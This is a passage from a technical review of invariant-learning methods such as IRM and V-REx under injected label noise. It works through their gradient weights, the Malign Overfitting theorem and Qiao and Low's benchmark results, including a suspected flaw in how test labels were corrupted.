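Here R̄ is the mean loss over the m training environments. Differentiating with respect to one environment's loss gives 1/m from the first term and (2λ/m)(Rₑ − R̄) from the second. (Changing Rₑ also moves R̄, but this has no effect because the deviations from the mean add up to zero.) The gradient from environment e therefore gets the weight

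(1/m)[2λ(Rₑ − R̄) + 1]

Suppose that there are two environments with losses of 0.50 and 0.52, and that λ = 100. The mean is 0.51, so the weights are

½[200 × (−0.01) + 1] = −1/2 and ½[200 × 0.01 + 1] = 3/2

The next step lowers the loss in the worse environment and raises it in the better one. A step raises an environment's loss whenever that loss is more than 1/(2λ), here 0.005, below the mean.

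The two weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum can be read as an extrapolation from the losses in the two environments. If the background matches the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, extrapolating linearly to an environment where it matches 75% of the time gives a predicted loss of −½ × 0.50 + 3/2 × 0.52 = 0.53.

The exact weights depend on whether the losses are added or averaged. Qiao and Low average them, but *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* adds them, which makes the ordinary loss count for more. With the same losses and a penalty weight of 100, adding gives the environments weights of 0 and 2, so training only pauses in the environment with the lower loss. Penalty weights from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

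Qiao and Low derive the weight, but its effect on memorized labels is again a hypothesis. Memorizing a label lowers the loss only in the environment that contains the example, so that environment's loss falls below the average. They suggest that the negative weight then undoes the memorization, while features that help in every environment remain.

This is plausible even though the negative weight also applies to the correctly labeled examples in the environment. Learning the shape lowers both losses, so its total weight in the example above is −1/2 + 3/2 = 1, and training continues to reinforce it. Memorizing a wrong label in the better environment lowers only that environment's loss, so its weight is −1/2.

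However, the same weights make the model memorize wrong labels faster in the environment with the higher loss. Mislabeled examples there get a weight of 3/2, three times what they would get if both environments counted equally. The losses can become equal because the model forgets some wrong labels in the lower-loss environment or because it memorizes more of them in the higher-loss one.

V-REx limits how many more wrong labels the network can memorize in one environment than in another, but not how many it can memorize in total. Suppose that each of two environments has 1,000 examples, 250 of them mislabeled, and that the network starts by predicting from shape alone with 75% confidence. Memorizing one wrong label at that confidence lowers the environment's loss by 0.0011. If the network memorizes ten more labels in one environment than in the other, that environment's loss is 0.011 lower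 and its weight turns negative. But if the network has memorized 125 labels in each environment, the losses are equal, their variance is zero and each environment has a weight of 1/2, as in ERM.

If every environment has the same rate of wrong labels and supplies equally many training examples, we would by default expect a single network to memorize wrong labels at the same pace in each. When the noise rates differ, V-REx has a different problem, covered later.

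### Noise from small batches

In Qiao and Low's measurements on Colored MNIST, IRM and V-REx memorize fewer wrong labels than ERM, so something delays memorization for longer than these calculations suggest. One possible cause is the randomness of training, because each step uses a small batch of examples and the penalties are very sensitive to differences between batches.

For the shape-only network at 75% confidence, the true value of G is zero, but an estimate from 32 examples is typically off by about 0.08. That is about twenty times the error needed to reverse the pull on a mislabeled example. V-REx is similarly sensitive. If two environments had identical true losses and each step used 32 examples from each, their measured losses would differ by more than 0.01 in almost nine out of ten steps, and one environment would then get a negative weight.

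So with λ = 100, many steps probably go backward for reasons unrelated to invariance. This agrees with Qiao and Low's observation that the IRM loss typically does not converge in the best-performing models. Frequent reversals might disrupt the many small, separate adjustments that memorization requires, while a feature shared by thousands of examples would recover quickly. But this is a guess, and the reversals could instead make training worse overall. If minibatch noise is responsible, the resistance to memorization should depend on batch size, which would be easy to test.

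### Why the other methods lack this brake

In ERM the multiplier is always 1. As long as the network has the capacity to memorize, fitting another wrong label lowers the training loss, and no term in the objective reverses the gradient.

Qiao and Low put Mixup in the same category because it does not explicitly penalize memorization, but they do not derive its gradient. A mislabeled image appears in a different blend each time, which could make its label harder to memorize, but Mixup never pushes the network away from a label it has begun to fit.

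GroupDRO comes closer because it uses the environments' losses. It trains only on the environment with the highest loss and gives the others a weight of zero. For losses of 0.50 and 0.52, the weights are 0 and 1.

| Method | Environment with loss 0.50 | Environment with loss 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, with equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| GroupDRO | 0 | 1 |
| V-REx, λ = 100 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

GroupDRO's weights are never negative, so it cannot unlearn memorized labels in the way that Qiao and Low propose for V-REx. When memorization lowers the loss in one environment, GroupDRO gives that environment less weight until the other environment's loss has caught up, but it does not push the lower loss back up. Qiao and Low expect GroupDRO to slow memorization for a while and then to memorize like ERM if training continues.

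When memorization proceeds evenly across environments, GroupDRO and V-REx differ less than they appear to in the table. Neither objective hinders memorization, so the losses can all fall to zero together.

### When the model fits every label

If a network fits all its training labels despite the invariance penalty, the penalty may no longer help. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Malign Overfitting* for a simple linear problem in which every label is correct.

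Each input in this problem is the sum of an invariant signal, a spurious signal and random noise. The invariant signal is a fixed direction multiplied by the class, +1 or −1. The spurious signal is another fixed direction, multiplied by the class and by a number θ between −1 and 1. The noise has many more dimensions than there are training examples. Only θ differs between environments. For example, it might be 1 in one training environment, where the spurious signal helps predict the class, and 0 in the other, where the signal is absent. The robust error is the classifier's error at the θ that is worst for it, which may be a negative θ that makes the spurious signal point to the wrong class.

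The theorem states that, for a suitable choice of signal strengths and number of dimensions, these things are all true with a probability of at least 99%:

- Some method finds a classifier with a robust error as low as desired.
- It is easy to find a classifier that fits every training label.
- Any method that fits every training label, with some minimum margin, has a robust error of at least 50%.

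The minimum margin can be arbitrarily small, as long as it is chosen in advance. The result is surprising because the ideal classifier, which uses only the invariant direction, also fits every training label. No method can reliably tell it apart from the many other classifiers that fit the data equally well.

The proof first shows that the classifier can be treated as a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The method learns about the two signal directions only from the training examples. In a space with very many dimensions, any part of the weights that is not a combination of the training inputs is therefore almost perpendicular to both signals and hardly affects the predictions.

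The rest of the proof shows that if the classifier fits the labels, that sum must include the spurious signal. Because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, the classifier can fit an example only if that example has, roughly speaking, a positive weight in the sum. But every example from the environment with θ = 1 contains some of the spurious signal. To cancel it, some of those examples would need negative weights, and the classifier would then misclassify them.

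For instance, suppose 800 examples come from the environment with θ = 1 and 100 from the one with θ = 0, all examples have equal weight, and the spurious signal is twice as long as the invariant one. The classifier then overlaps with the spurious signal (800 × 4)/(900 × 1) ≈ 3.6 times as much as with the invariant signal. The classifier does worse than chance in any environment where θ is below −0.28.

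This resembles the failure of ERM in the previous section, where the network uses details of individual examples to fit whatever its main feature gets wrong, but the theorem covers every method that fits the training data, whatever penalty it uses. It generally requires the spurious signal to be sufficiently stronger than the invariant one, although similar strengths are enough if one environment is much smaller than the other or the margin is large. The proof also covers only linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues believe the result extends to nonlinear ones but leave that for future work.

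The theorem matters for IRM and V-REx only if they fit all the training labels. In simulations with 800 and 100 examples, IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO and two other methods that use environment labels all did so once there were enough dimensions. With few dimensions, the invariance methods had a much lower robust error than ERM, but this advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew, until IRM was practically identical to ERM.

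Wald and colleagues also explain why IRMv1 ends up with the same classifier that ERM tends toward. Once a classifier fits every label, an example's contribution to the penalty shrinks almost exponentially as its margin grows, so the examples with the smallest margin dominate. The penalty is then lowest for the classifier whose smallest margin is as large as possible, which is also the one ERM favors. Their proof adds a penalty on the size of the weights and lets it shrink to zero. It describes the best solution to that problem but doesn't show whether training a real network would reach it in a reasonable time.

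A classifier can fit every label even when its confidence is low, for example when every example has a logit of only 0.01, as the single-example formula would predict. The theorem still applies to such a classifier because it divides the margin by the size of the weights, which cancels the effect of scaling the classifier down. A network benefits from the penalty only if it leaves some training labels unfitted. IRM and V-REx leave many labels unfitted on Colored MNIST with 25% wrong labels, so their success there does not contradict the theorem.

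The method that succeeds in the theorem applies the invariance constraint only when fitting two parameters, which are too few to memorize the data. It first trains one classifier per environment on half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining these classifiers, under the constraint that the average score for the positive class is the same in both environments. When θ is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, this constraint makes the method rely almost entirely on the classifier from the second environment, where the training data contained no spurious signal.

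Wald and colleagues tested an invariance penalty on Waterbirds, using logistic regression on up to 2,500 random features computed from a pretrained network. Unlike IRMv1 and V-REx, their penalty directly penalizes the difference between the two backgrounds in how often the classifier misses a waterbird. Added to ordinary training, it reduced that difference as long as there were too few features to fit all the training labels. From about 1,000 features on, the classifier fitted all the labels and the penalty stopped working. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features.

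## Colored MNIST, where invariant learning wins

Qiao and Low found a large advantage for IRM and V-REx only on Colored MNIST. In this dataset, color agrees with the label on 85% of training images on average but only 10% of test images, so a classifier that relies on color gets most test images wrong.

They trained a small convolutional network from scratch for 5,000 steps, without data augmentation, and evaluated it after the last step. For each method and noise rate, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and kept the one that did best on a small validation set from the test distribution. They ran the search three times and averaged the results.

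The comparison adds CORAL, IB-IRM, Fish and Fishr to the usual five methods. IB-IRM is IRM with an extra penalty on how much information the features carry. Fish rewards training steps whose gradients point the same way in every environment. Fishr measures how much the gradients vary from example to example within each environment, and penalizes differences in that variation between environments. The table gives test-environment accuracy in percent, with standard errors.

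| Method | No noise | η = 0.10 | η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1 ± 0.1 | 77.8 ± 1.9 | 39.5 ± 1.2 |
| Mixup | 97.3 ± 0.2 | 82.3 ± 0.9 | 24.7 ± 1.9 |
| GroupDRO | 97.3 ± 0.1 | 84.5 ± 1.7 | 48.3 ± 1.0 |
| IRM | 96.8 ± 0.3 | 86.5 ± 3.8 | 73.2 ± 9.1 |
| V-REx | 96.7 ± 0.1 | 84.1 ± 1.8 | 57.8 ± 2.0 |
| CORAL | 97.1 ± 0.2 | 77.3 ± 1.4 | 37.2 ± 0.7 |
| IB-IRM | 96.5 ± 0.5 | 83.7 ± 4.4 | 71.3 ± 5.8 |
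| Fish | 97.2 ± 0.2 | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 37.7 ± 1.3 |
| Fishr | 97.3 ± 0.0 | 82.0 ± 1.3 | 67.6 ± 9.4 |

Without noise, every method reaches about 97% accuracy. Color agrees with the label in 85% of training images on average, which still leaves thousands of images with the unusual color. These are apparently enough for ordinary training to learn the shapes of the digits.

At a noise rate of 25%, ERM's accuracy falls to 39.5%, which is worse than guessing. Compared with ERM, V-REx is 18 points more accurate and IRM is 34 points more accurate. The V-REx result is more dependable because IRM's results varied so much. IRM's three scores average 73.2% with a standard error of 9.1, so at least one must be about 82% or higher and at least one about 64% or lower.

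Using the environment labels is not enough by itself to beat ERM, since CORAL and Fish use them and do no better. Mixup beats ERM by 4.5 points at a noise rate of 10%, but it has the lowest score of any method at 25%.

Qiao and Low also tested the five main methods at noise rates of 5% and 15%. At 5%, they all score between 89.2% and 91.1%. At 15%, ERM drops to 63.1%, while V-REx still scores 82.3%.

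### Memorization and test error

The networks trained with IRM and V-REx also reproduce fewer of the wrong labels in their training data. At a noise rate of 25%, the ERM network reproduces the wrong label for 74.5% of the mislabeled training images, compared with 41.2% for V-REx and 26.8% for IRM. Across methods and noise rates, networks that memorize more wrong labels tend to make more test errors, a correlation Qiao and Low describe as strong.

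They then trained for 20,000 steps at the 25% noise rate to see whether the IRM and V-REx penalties only delay memorization. Networks trained with strong penalties did not memorize the wrong labels severely, while those trained with ERM, Mixup and GroupDRO memorized them. GroupDRO had looked fairly robust after 5,000 steps, so its resistance was temporary, as their analysis of its objective had suggested.

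The penalties seem to reduce memorization here, which is the first of the three steps from wrong labels to OOD accuracy. It is harder to tell whether that is why test accuracy improves. At a noise rate of 5%, ERM memorized 26.6% of the wrong labels and V-REx 8.3%, but V-REx's test accuracy was only 1.7 points higher (90.9% against 89.2%). The gap may be small because there were few wrong labels to memorize. The large differences in accuracy appear at higher noise rates, where something else changes too.

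### Flipping the label before or after coloring

In the standard construction, color is assigned based on the label after flipping, so wrong labels make shape a worse predictor of the recorded label but don't affect how well color predicts it. If the labels were flipped after the images were colored, both features would become less reliable, and shape would always remain the better predictor. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the recorded label in training, averaged over the two environments.

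| Noise rate η | Shape | Color, if the label flips before coloring | Color, if the label flips after coloring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 85% | 81.5% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 85% | 78% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 85% | 74.5% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% | 67.5% |

In the standard order, color predicts the recorded label better than shape does once the noise rate exceeds 15%. At a noise rate of 25%, the label matches color in 65% of the images where shape and color indicate different classes, so the classifier with the lowest possible error on new data from the training environments would always follow color. Its accuracy in the test environment would be 10%. This failure doesn't involve memorization, and unlimited training data would not prevent it.

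With the other order, shape predicts the label more accurately than color by (1−γ)(1−2η), which is positive at every noise rate below 50%. Theorem 4.2 describes this case, in which ERM goes wrong only because the dataset is finite.

The order also changes the theorem's counts. If the color follows the flipped label, a classifier that uses only color has to memorize n(1−γ) examples whatever the noise rate, while one that uses only shape still has to memorize nη. The condition for the color classifier to have the smaller weights becomes

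I − S ≥ n(1−γ−η)C

where I and S are, as before, the squared weights on the invariant and spurious features, and C is the amount that each memorized example adds. At a noise rate of 25%, with 1,000 examples and γ = 0.85, the right-hand side is −100C. It would be +75C if the labels flipped after coloring. So above a noise rate of 15%, the argument no longer needs the doubtful assumption that the invariant features require larger weights.

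The original IRM experiment, by Arjovsky and colleagues, suggests that ERM can fail on this dataset with very little memorization. With 25% of labels flipped, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. Color alone gives 85% in training, so the network had memorized very little. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test environment, not far below the 73.0% that an ERM network scored using only grayscale images.

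The randomness of small batches also can't explain how IRM avoided relying on color in that experiment. *Fishr* (2021), which introduced the method of that name, reports that the IRM experiment used batches of 25,000 images, half of the training set, and a penalty weight of about 91,000. Batches that large have very little randomness. The experiment is weaker evidence about memorization, since training lasted only 501 passes over the data.

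Qiao and Low do not state whether they flipped labels before or after coloring the images when they varied the noise rate, but they probably flipped them before, as is standard. They write that color alone gives 85% training accuracy, which is true of noisy labels only if the color follows the flipped label. ERM's score of 39.5% would also be hard to explain if they had flipped the labels after coloring. In that case, 75% of the training images whose color and shape conflicted would have had a label that matched their shape, and it would be very surprising for a network to learn the opposite rule.

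### The accuracy ceiling

IRM's score of 73.2% could be nearly perfect or fairly poor, depending on whether the test labels are noisy too. In the original dataset they are. A classifier that reads digits correctly 97% of the time would then agree with only

0.97 × 0.75 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 73.5%

of the recorded test labels, and IRM would have almost nothing left to gain. With clean test labels, the ceiling is about 97%.

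Qiao and Low write that they added noise to the training environments, which implies that the test labels were clean. Their results make this less certain, because the best average score at each noise rate is just below the highest accuracy possible with noisy test labels. At noise rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%, the best average scores are 91.1%, 86.5%, 82.3% and 73.2%, and the ceilings for noisy test labels would be 92.3%, 87.6%, 82.9% and 73.5%.

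This is probably a coincidence, because individual runs must have scored well above it. At a noise rate of 25%, IRM had at least one score of 82% or more, and the standard errors for IB-IRM and Fishr imply that each had at least one score of about 77%. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong, even perfect recognition of the digits would give only 75%. A network could exceed that only by using color backwards, which nothing in the training data directly rewards.

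An older result also fits clean labels better. In what should be nearly the same experiment, but with noisy test labels, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 30.0% for ERM. Suppose that the network is always right when shape and color agree, and that it follows shape on a share s of the conflicting images. Its accuracy in the test environment is then

0.1 + 0.65s with 25% noisy test labels

0.1 + 0.9s with clean test labels

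A score of 30.0% on noisy labels means that s is about 0.31, which corresponds to 38% on clean labels. Qiao and Low got 39.5%.

The test labels were therefore probably clean, and IRM's average was about 24 points below the maximum possible accuracy. IRM learned to classify digits by shape most of the time, much more in some runs than in others.

### How much of the memorization is color

If the color follows the flipped label, the memorization measure does not separate memorization from reliance on color. The color of a mislabeled training image then matches its wrong label 85% of the time, and a network that relies on color will reproduce those wrong labels without memorizing the images.

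In the same simple model, a network that follows shape on a share s of the conflicting images would reproduce 0.85(1−s) of the wrong labels without memorizing any of them. Its error on clean test labels would be 0.9(1−s). The measured memorization should therefore be at least 0.94 times the test error, so some of the correlation between them comes from how the dataset is built.

The table applies this model to the results at a noise rate of 25%. The two columns on the right come from the model and are not in the paper.

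| Method | Test accuracy | Wrong labels reproduced | Expected from color alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.5% | 74.5% | 57.1% | 17.4 |
| Mixup | 24.7% | 77.7% | 71.1% | 6.6 |
| GroupDRO | 48.3% | 54.5% | 48.8% | 5.7 |
| V-REx | 57.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% | 1.3 |
| IRM | 73.2% | 26.8% | 25.3% | 1.5 |

The V-REx and IRM networks' use of color explains nearly all of their apparent memorization. For V-REx, the values expected from color use are within two points of the measured values at all four noise rates. This agreement suggests that the labels were flipped before coloring, because otherwise color could account for at most 15% of the wrong labels. For ERM, color use leaves 11 to 19 points unexplained at every noise rate, so ERM does memorize. The claim that the penalties reduce memorization still holds after this correction and, if anything, looks stronger.

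The results give less support to the claim that less memorization leads to less reliance on color. Mixup has a much smaller remainder than ERM, but its test accuracy is 15 points lower. This makes sense if color is the better predictor in training. A method that discourages memorization without penalizing color leaves the network with the best general rule available, which at this noise rate is to predict from color. IRM and V-REx do better because they also penalize reliance on a feature whose reliability differs between the environments.

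Noise rates below 15% are a better test of whether memorization itself causes harm, because shape is then a better predictor than color. At 10%, 61% of the conflicting training images have recorded labels that match their shape, so a network that learned the best general rule would always go by shape and score about 97%. ERM scored 77.8%, so it followed shape on only about 75% of the conflicting test images. A network that memorizes its training images and treats each new image like the most similar one it has seen would make this kind of mistake.

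There, V-REx beats ERM by 6 points and IRM beats it by almost 9, with standard errors of 2.6 and 4.2 points on these differences. GroupDRO, which has no lasting resistance to memorization, is ahead of ERM by nearly 7. These leads are probably closer to the benefit of noise robustness on Colored MNIST than the 34-point lead at a noise rate of 25%. The best check would be to repeat the experiment with labels flipped after the images are colored. Noise enters a dataset of existing photographs in the same way, since flipping the label of a face in CelebA, for example, leaves the person's gender unchanged.

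### Other advantages of the benchmark

The training environments differ in a way the penalties can detect. Color predicts the wrong label twice as often in one as in the other, while shape and the noise rate are the same in both. Apart from sampling error and uneven memorization, any difference in loss between them is therefore a sign that the network uses color.

The test environment then makes the use of color as costly as possible, short of reversing it completely. At a noise rate of 25%, the simple model implies that ERM follows shape on 33% of the conflicting images, V-REx on 53% and IRM on 70%. Keeping the networks the same and changing only how often the color is right in the test data gives these accuracies on clean labels:

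| Color agrees with the test label | ERM | V-REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 58% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 77% | 85% |
| 85% | 90% | 93% | 96% |

If color were as reliable in the test data as in training, IRM's lead would shrink from 34 points to 6. The benefit of invariance therefore depends heavily on how badly the spurious feature fails in the new data, and few real shifts reverse a correlation as completely as Colored MNIST does.

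The last advantage is a validation set drawn from the test distribution, because choosing hyperparameters on the training environments favors networks that classify by color once the noise rate exceeds 15%. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) raises the wider concern that the field's common evaluation protocol can leak information about the test data into results.

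One way to choose settings without test data, while still taking the environments into account, is to hold out each training environment in turn and keep the settings that do best on the one held out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried this on the standard Colored MNIST, using each of the three environments in turn as the test set. IRM averaged 36.3% and ERM 34.2%, both far below their scores with settings chosen on test data. With only two training environments, holding one out leaves IRM a single environment to train on and nothing to compare it with.

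## Results with injected label noise on photographs and text

Qiao and Low ran the same five methods on photographs and text as on Colored MNIST, again with 20 random settings per method and three repetitions. The main difference is that these networks were pretrained. For photographs they used ResNet-50, a common image network pretrained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For the comments in CivilComments they used DistilBERT, a small language model. They flipped 10% or 25% of the labels and trained each network for 5,000 steps.

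On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, they kept the settings and the training step with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Stopping early this way can itself limit memorization. On the domain-shift datasets, they always used the network from the last training step and chose the settings using 20% of the test environment's data.

Each of the two environments in Waterbirds+ has about 2,400 images. The bird is on the unusual background in about 80 images in the first environment and about 160 in the second.

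In the plain versions, ERM samples equally from all four groups. This is probably why its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without noise is 86.7%, far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for ordinary training. A penalty has to improve on this higher baseline to show any benefit.

### Worst-group accuracy

Each cell in the table gives worst-group accuracy in percent at 0%, 10% and 25% injected label noise. Mixup has no results for text because it can't blend words the way it blends pixels.

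| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | GroupDRO | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 / 64.6 / 50.4 | 79.8 / 61.8 / 51.3 | 82.6 / 65.6 / 51.2 | 78.5 / 63.3 / 47.8 | 78.3 / 66.6 / 51.9 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 / 65.4 / 55.0 | 71.1 / 64.6 / 52.6 | 71.9 / 61.7 / 57.0 | 75.4 / 62.4 / 53.0 | 73.9 / 69.9 / 50.0 |
| CivilComments+ | 69.2 / 59.8 / 52.5 | – | 73.3 / 60.2 / 52.2 | 60.3 / 54.8 / 50.3 | 64.5 / 58.7 / 54.9 |
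| Waterbirds | 86.7 / 61.4 / 48.8 | 88.0 / 56.9 / 50.4 | 84.9 / 61.9 / 47.7 | 87.0 / 58.8 / 48.3 | 87.4 / 59.2 / 46.8 |
| CelebA | 88.1 / 63.1 / 50.2 | 87.6 / 63.0 / 49.5 | 88.0 / 59.3 / 49.0 | 86.9 / 61.7 / 51.2 | 89.3 / 60.2 / 49.5 |
| CivilComments | 89.8 / 67.9 / 55.4 | – | 91.9 / 69.7 / 55.4 | 89.2 / 66.9 / 54.2 | 89.6 / 69.0 / 56.0 |

The paper's main text and appendix differ on which CelebA results belong to Mixup, GroupDRO and IRM. The table follows the appendix, where IRM scores 61.7% at 10% noise. The main text gives 59.3%, and both scores are below ERM's.

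At 10% noise, IRM is behind ERM on all six datasets, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. None of these gaps is more than twice its standard error, but a method with a real advantage would be unlikely to do worse on all six. On Colored MNIST at the same noise rate, IRM was almost 9 points ahead.

V-REx does better than ERM on three of the six datasets and worse on the other three. It leads by 2.0 points on Waterbirds+ (standard error of the difference 1.0), 4.5 on CelebA+ (standard error 2.8) and 1.1 on CivilComments. It trails by 2.2 on Waterbirds, 2.9 on CelebA and 1.1 on CivilComments+. Averaged over the six, it leads by about 0.2 points.

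V-REx looks better when each method is compared with its own noise-free score. On Waterbirds+, it loses 11.7 points when 10% of the labels are wrong, while ERM loses 16.9. It also loses less than ERM on CelebA+ (4.0 against 6.3) and CivilComments+ (5.8 against 9.4). IRM loses about twice as much as ERM on CelebA+ (13.0 points). It loses only 5.5 points on CivilComments+, mostly because its noise-free score was already low, at 60.3%.

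The best sign of useful noise robustness in these results is on Waterbirds+, where V-REx goes from 3.2 points behind ERM to 2.0 ahead. That change is too large to be variation between the three repetitions, but the other methods don't support the idea that noise resistance explains it. Of the four additional methods Qiao and Low ran on Waterbirds+, Fish scored 66.4% at 10% noise, almost the same as V-REx, though it was no better than ERM on noisy Colored MNIST. IB-IRM and Fishr, which resisted the noise on Colored MNIST, scored 60.8% and 62.1%, both below ERM.

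It is also odd that V-REx does worse than ERM on plain Waterbirds and CelebA. A classifier that uses the background has a low loss on landbirds on land and a high loss on waterbirds on land. V-REx penalizes this difference in the plain version, where the two groups are separate environments. The two environments are much more alike in the plus version, so there is less difference to penalize.

### Scores near 50%

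At 25% noise, every score in the table is between 46.8% and 57.0%, and on Waterbirds+ all nine methods score between 47.8% and 53.5%. Guessing gives 50%, so we can't use these scores to distinguish noise-robust methods from the others.

Qiao and Low report an average accuracy on CelebA of 67.2% with 10% label noise and 52.3% with 25%. Random flips at these rates should not reduce accuracy this much. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) also used ERM to train a ResNet-50 on CelebA with flipped labels, and average accuracy was 92.7% with 10% noise and still 85.8% with 30%. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed on CelebA, from 48.7% without noise to 48.5% with 30%, but fell from 68.7% to 62.9% on Waterbirds.

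The number of environments also affects how much accuracy the methods lose, which is hard to explain by training. With 10% label noise, they lose 20 to 31 points of worst-group accuracy on the plain versions but only 4 to 18 on the plus versions, which contain the same examples split into a different number of environments.

Wrong labels in the test data would explain both facts. If a classifier's true accuracy in a two-class problem is a, and each test label has been through k independent rounds of flipping at rate η, the measured accuracy is

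0.5 + (a − 0.5)(1 − 2η)ᵏ

In the next table, k is the number of environments and a is ERM's noise-free average accuracy. The predictions are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Dataset | k | Noise-free | 10% noise, predicted | 10% noise, reported | 25% noise, predicted | 25% noise, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA+ | 2 | 91.9 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 60.5 | 60.3 |
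| CelebA | 4 | 93.5 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| Waterbirds+ | 2 | 90.3 | 75.8 | 73.5 | 60.1 | 55.7 |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 91.9 | 67.2 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 50.3 |

The CelebA predictions are all within 0.6 points. The Waterbirds scores are somewhat lower than predicted, which makes sense because the formula assumes that noise doesn't harm the network itself, and Waterbirds has far fewer training images. It looks as if the program flipped the same labels once for every environment, in the test data as well as the training data. Qiao and Low write that they added noise to the training environments, so this would be a mistake in the code. They have released the code, so someone could check.

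All five methods average between 52.1% and 52.6% accuracy on CelebA, with standard errors of at most 0.1. A ceiling imposed by wrong test labels would produce scores this close and consistent. Poor training could also give scores near 50%, but it would be very unlikely to make them so uniform.

If this explanation is right, the comparisons at 10% noise are still informative, but they understate the real differences between methods. Under the formula, a measured difference is 64% of its true size with two environments and 41% with four. V-REx's lead on CelebA+ and its deficit on CelebA would each really be about 7 points. Correcting the differences increases their standard errors in the same proportion, so neither result becomes more certain. At 25% noise, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 2.5 points with two environments and 0.6 with four.

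### Did the penalties reduce memorization?

The penalties might prevent memorization, as they do on Colored MNIST, but still not help the worst group. Or they might not prevent memorization, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about whether preventing it would help.

Qiao and Low report memorization on Waterbirds and Waterbirds+, again in percent of the wrong training labels.

| Method | Waterbirds+, 10% | Waterbirds+, 25% | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 25% |
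|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3 ± 3.8 | 35.1 ± 0.7 | 33.4 ± 0.7 | 58.4 ± 5.6 |
| Mixup | 28.2 ± 3.6 | 34.6 ± 0.6 | 34.9 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 3.0 |
| GroupDRO | 23.4 ± 2.1 | 36.3 ± 0.6 | 32.9 ± 0.1 | 57.3 ± 3.7 |
| IRM | 27.3 ± 5.6 | 38.7 ± 1.8 | 30.4 ± 0.9 | 54.3 ± 4.7 |
| V-REx | 24.8 ± 4.9 | 37.8 ± 0.9 | 35.3 ± 0.9 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |

On Waterbirds+ at 25% noise, IRM reproduces 38.7% of the wrong labels and V-REx 37.8%, slightly more than ERM's 35.1%. On Colored MNIST at the same noise rate, IRM reproduces 26.8% and ERM 74.5%. At 10% noise, the differences on Waterbirds+ are smaller than their standard errors. IRM and V-REx therefore show no noise robustness on Waterbirds+ that could improve their OOD accuracy.

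The results on plain Waterbirds slightly support the other explanation. At 10% noise, IRM memorizes 3.0 points less than ERM, but its worst-group accuracy is 2.6 points lower. At 25%, V-REx memorizes about 10 points less than ERM and is 2.0 points less accurate. The effects are small, and the accuracy scores at 25% noise are close to meaningless.

The measure has its own problems. With two classes, any mistake on a mislabeled image counts as memorization. And if the program flipped the training labels repeatedly too, some of the labels it counted as wrong would have been flipped back to the right class, and a network would reproduce them just by recognizing the bird. This would help explain why the four-environment version has such high figures at 25% noise, even though the two versions contain the same images.

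Qiao and Low attribute the lower memorization on Waterbirds to pretraining and early stopping, since a pretrained network can reach its best validation score before it fits many wrong labels. The penalties may also have been too weak in the selected networks, because a random search may not pick the large penalty weights needed.

CelebA+ gave the network even less opportunity for memorization. With batches of 16 images from each environment, 5,000 steps used 160,000 images, and the training set has about 163,000. The network therefore saw most images about once, which is hardly enough to memorize their labels. In plain CelebA, by contrast, balanced sampling would have shown the network each of the 1,387 blond men almost 60 times.

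### Domain shifts

The domain-shift results avoid the problem of scores near 50%. With 25% noise, ERM still classifies 87.4% of the PACS photographs correctly, which would be impossible if a quarter of the test labels were wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over each dataset's four test environments, first for 10% noise and then for 25%.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
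|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0 / 74.5 | 75.0 / 71.9 | 62.2 / 54.9 | 52.1 / 48.5 |
| Mixup | 83.6 / 75.2 | 75.5 / 71.9 | 63.9 / 57.5 | 53.2 / 51.3 |
| GroupDRO | 82.4 / 74.7 | 75.1 / 71.2 | 61.3 / 54.1 | 51.8 / 50.6 |
| IRM | 80.4 / 71.0 | 74.6 / 70.3 | 61.2 / 53.9 | 48.3 / 44.4 |
| V-REx | 81.4 / 73.5 | 75.0 / 71.8 | 60.6 / 53.0 | 48.3 / 48.9 |

Mixup is best or tied for best in all eight comparisons. IRM is behind ERM in all eight, and V-REx is ahead of ERM only on TerraIncognita with 25% noise, by 0.4 points. Averaged over the four datasets at 25% noise, Mixup is about 1.5 points ahead of ERM and IRM is about 2.5 points behind it.

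Qiao and Low did not test these datasets without added noise, so the noise-free scores used here come from Krueger and colleagues. In those results, V-REx was 0.1 points ahead of ERM on PACS and 0.8 behind on OfficeHome. With 25% noise, it is 1.0 behind on PACS and 1.9 behind on OfficeHome. If V-REx were protecting the network from wrong labels, it should have gained on ERM when noise was added. From 10% to 25% noise, V-REx loses slightly less than ERM on average (4.5 points against 5.4), but only because its score on TerraIncognita rises.

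Some large differences between test environments don't show up in the averages. On PACS with 25% label noise, IRM scores 90.0% and ERM 87.4% when the test images are photographs, but IRM falls to 56.4% and ERM to 69.3% when they are sketches. Mixup's lead on TerraIncognita comes mostly from one camera location, where it scores 62.2% and ERM scores 52.3%. At two of the other three locations, it does slightly worse than ERM.

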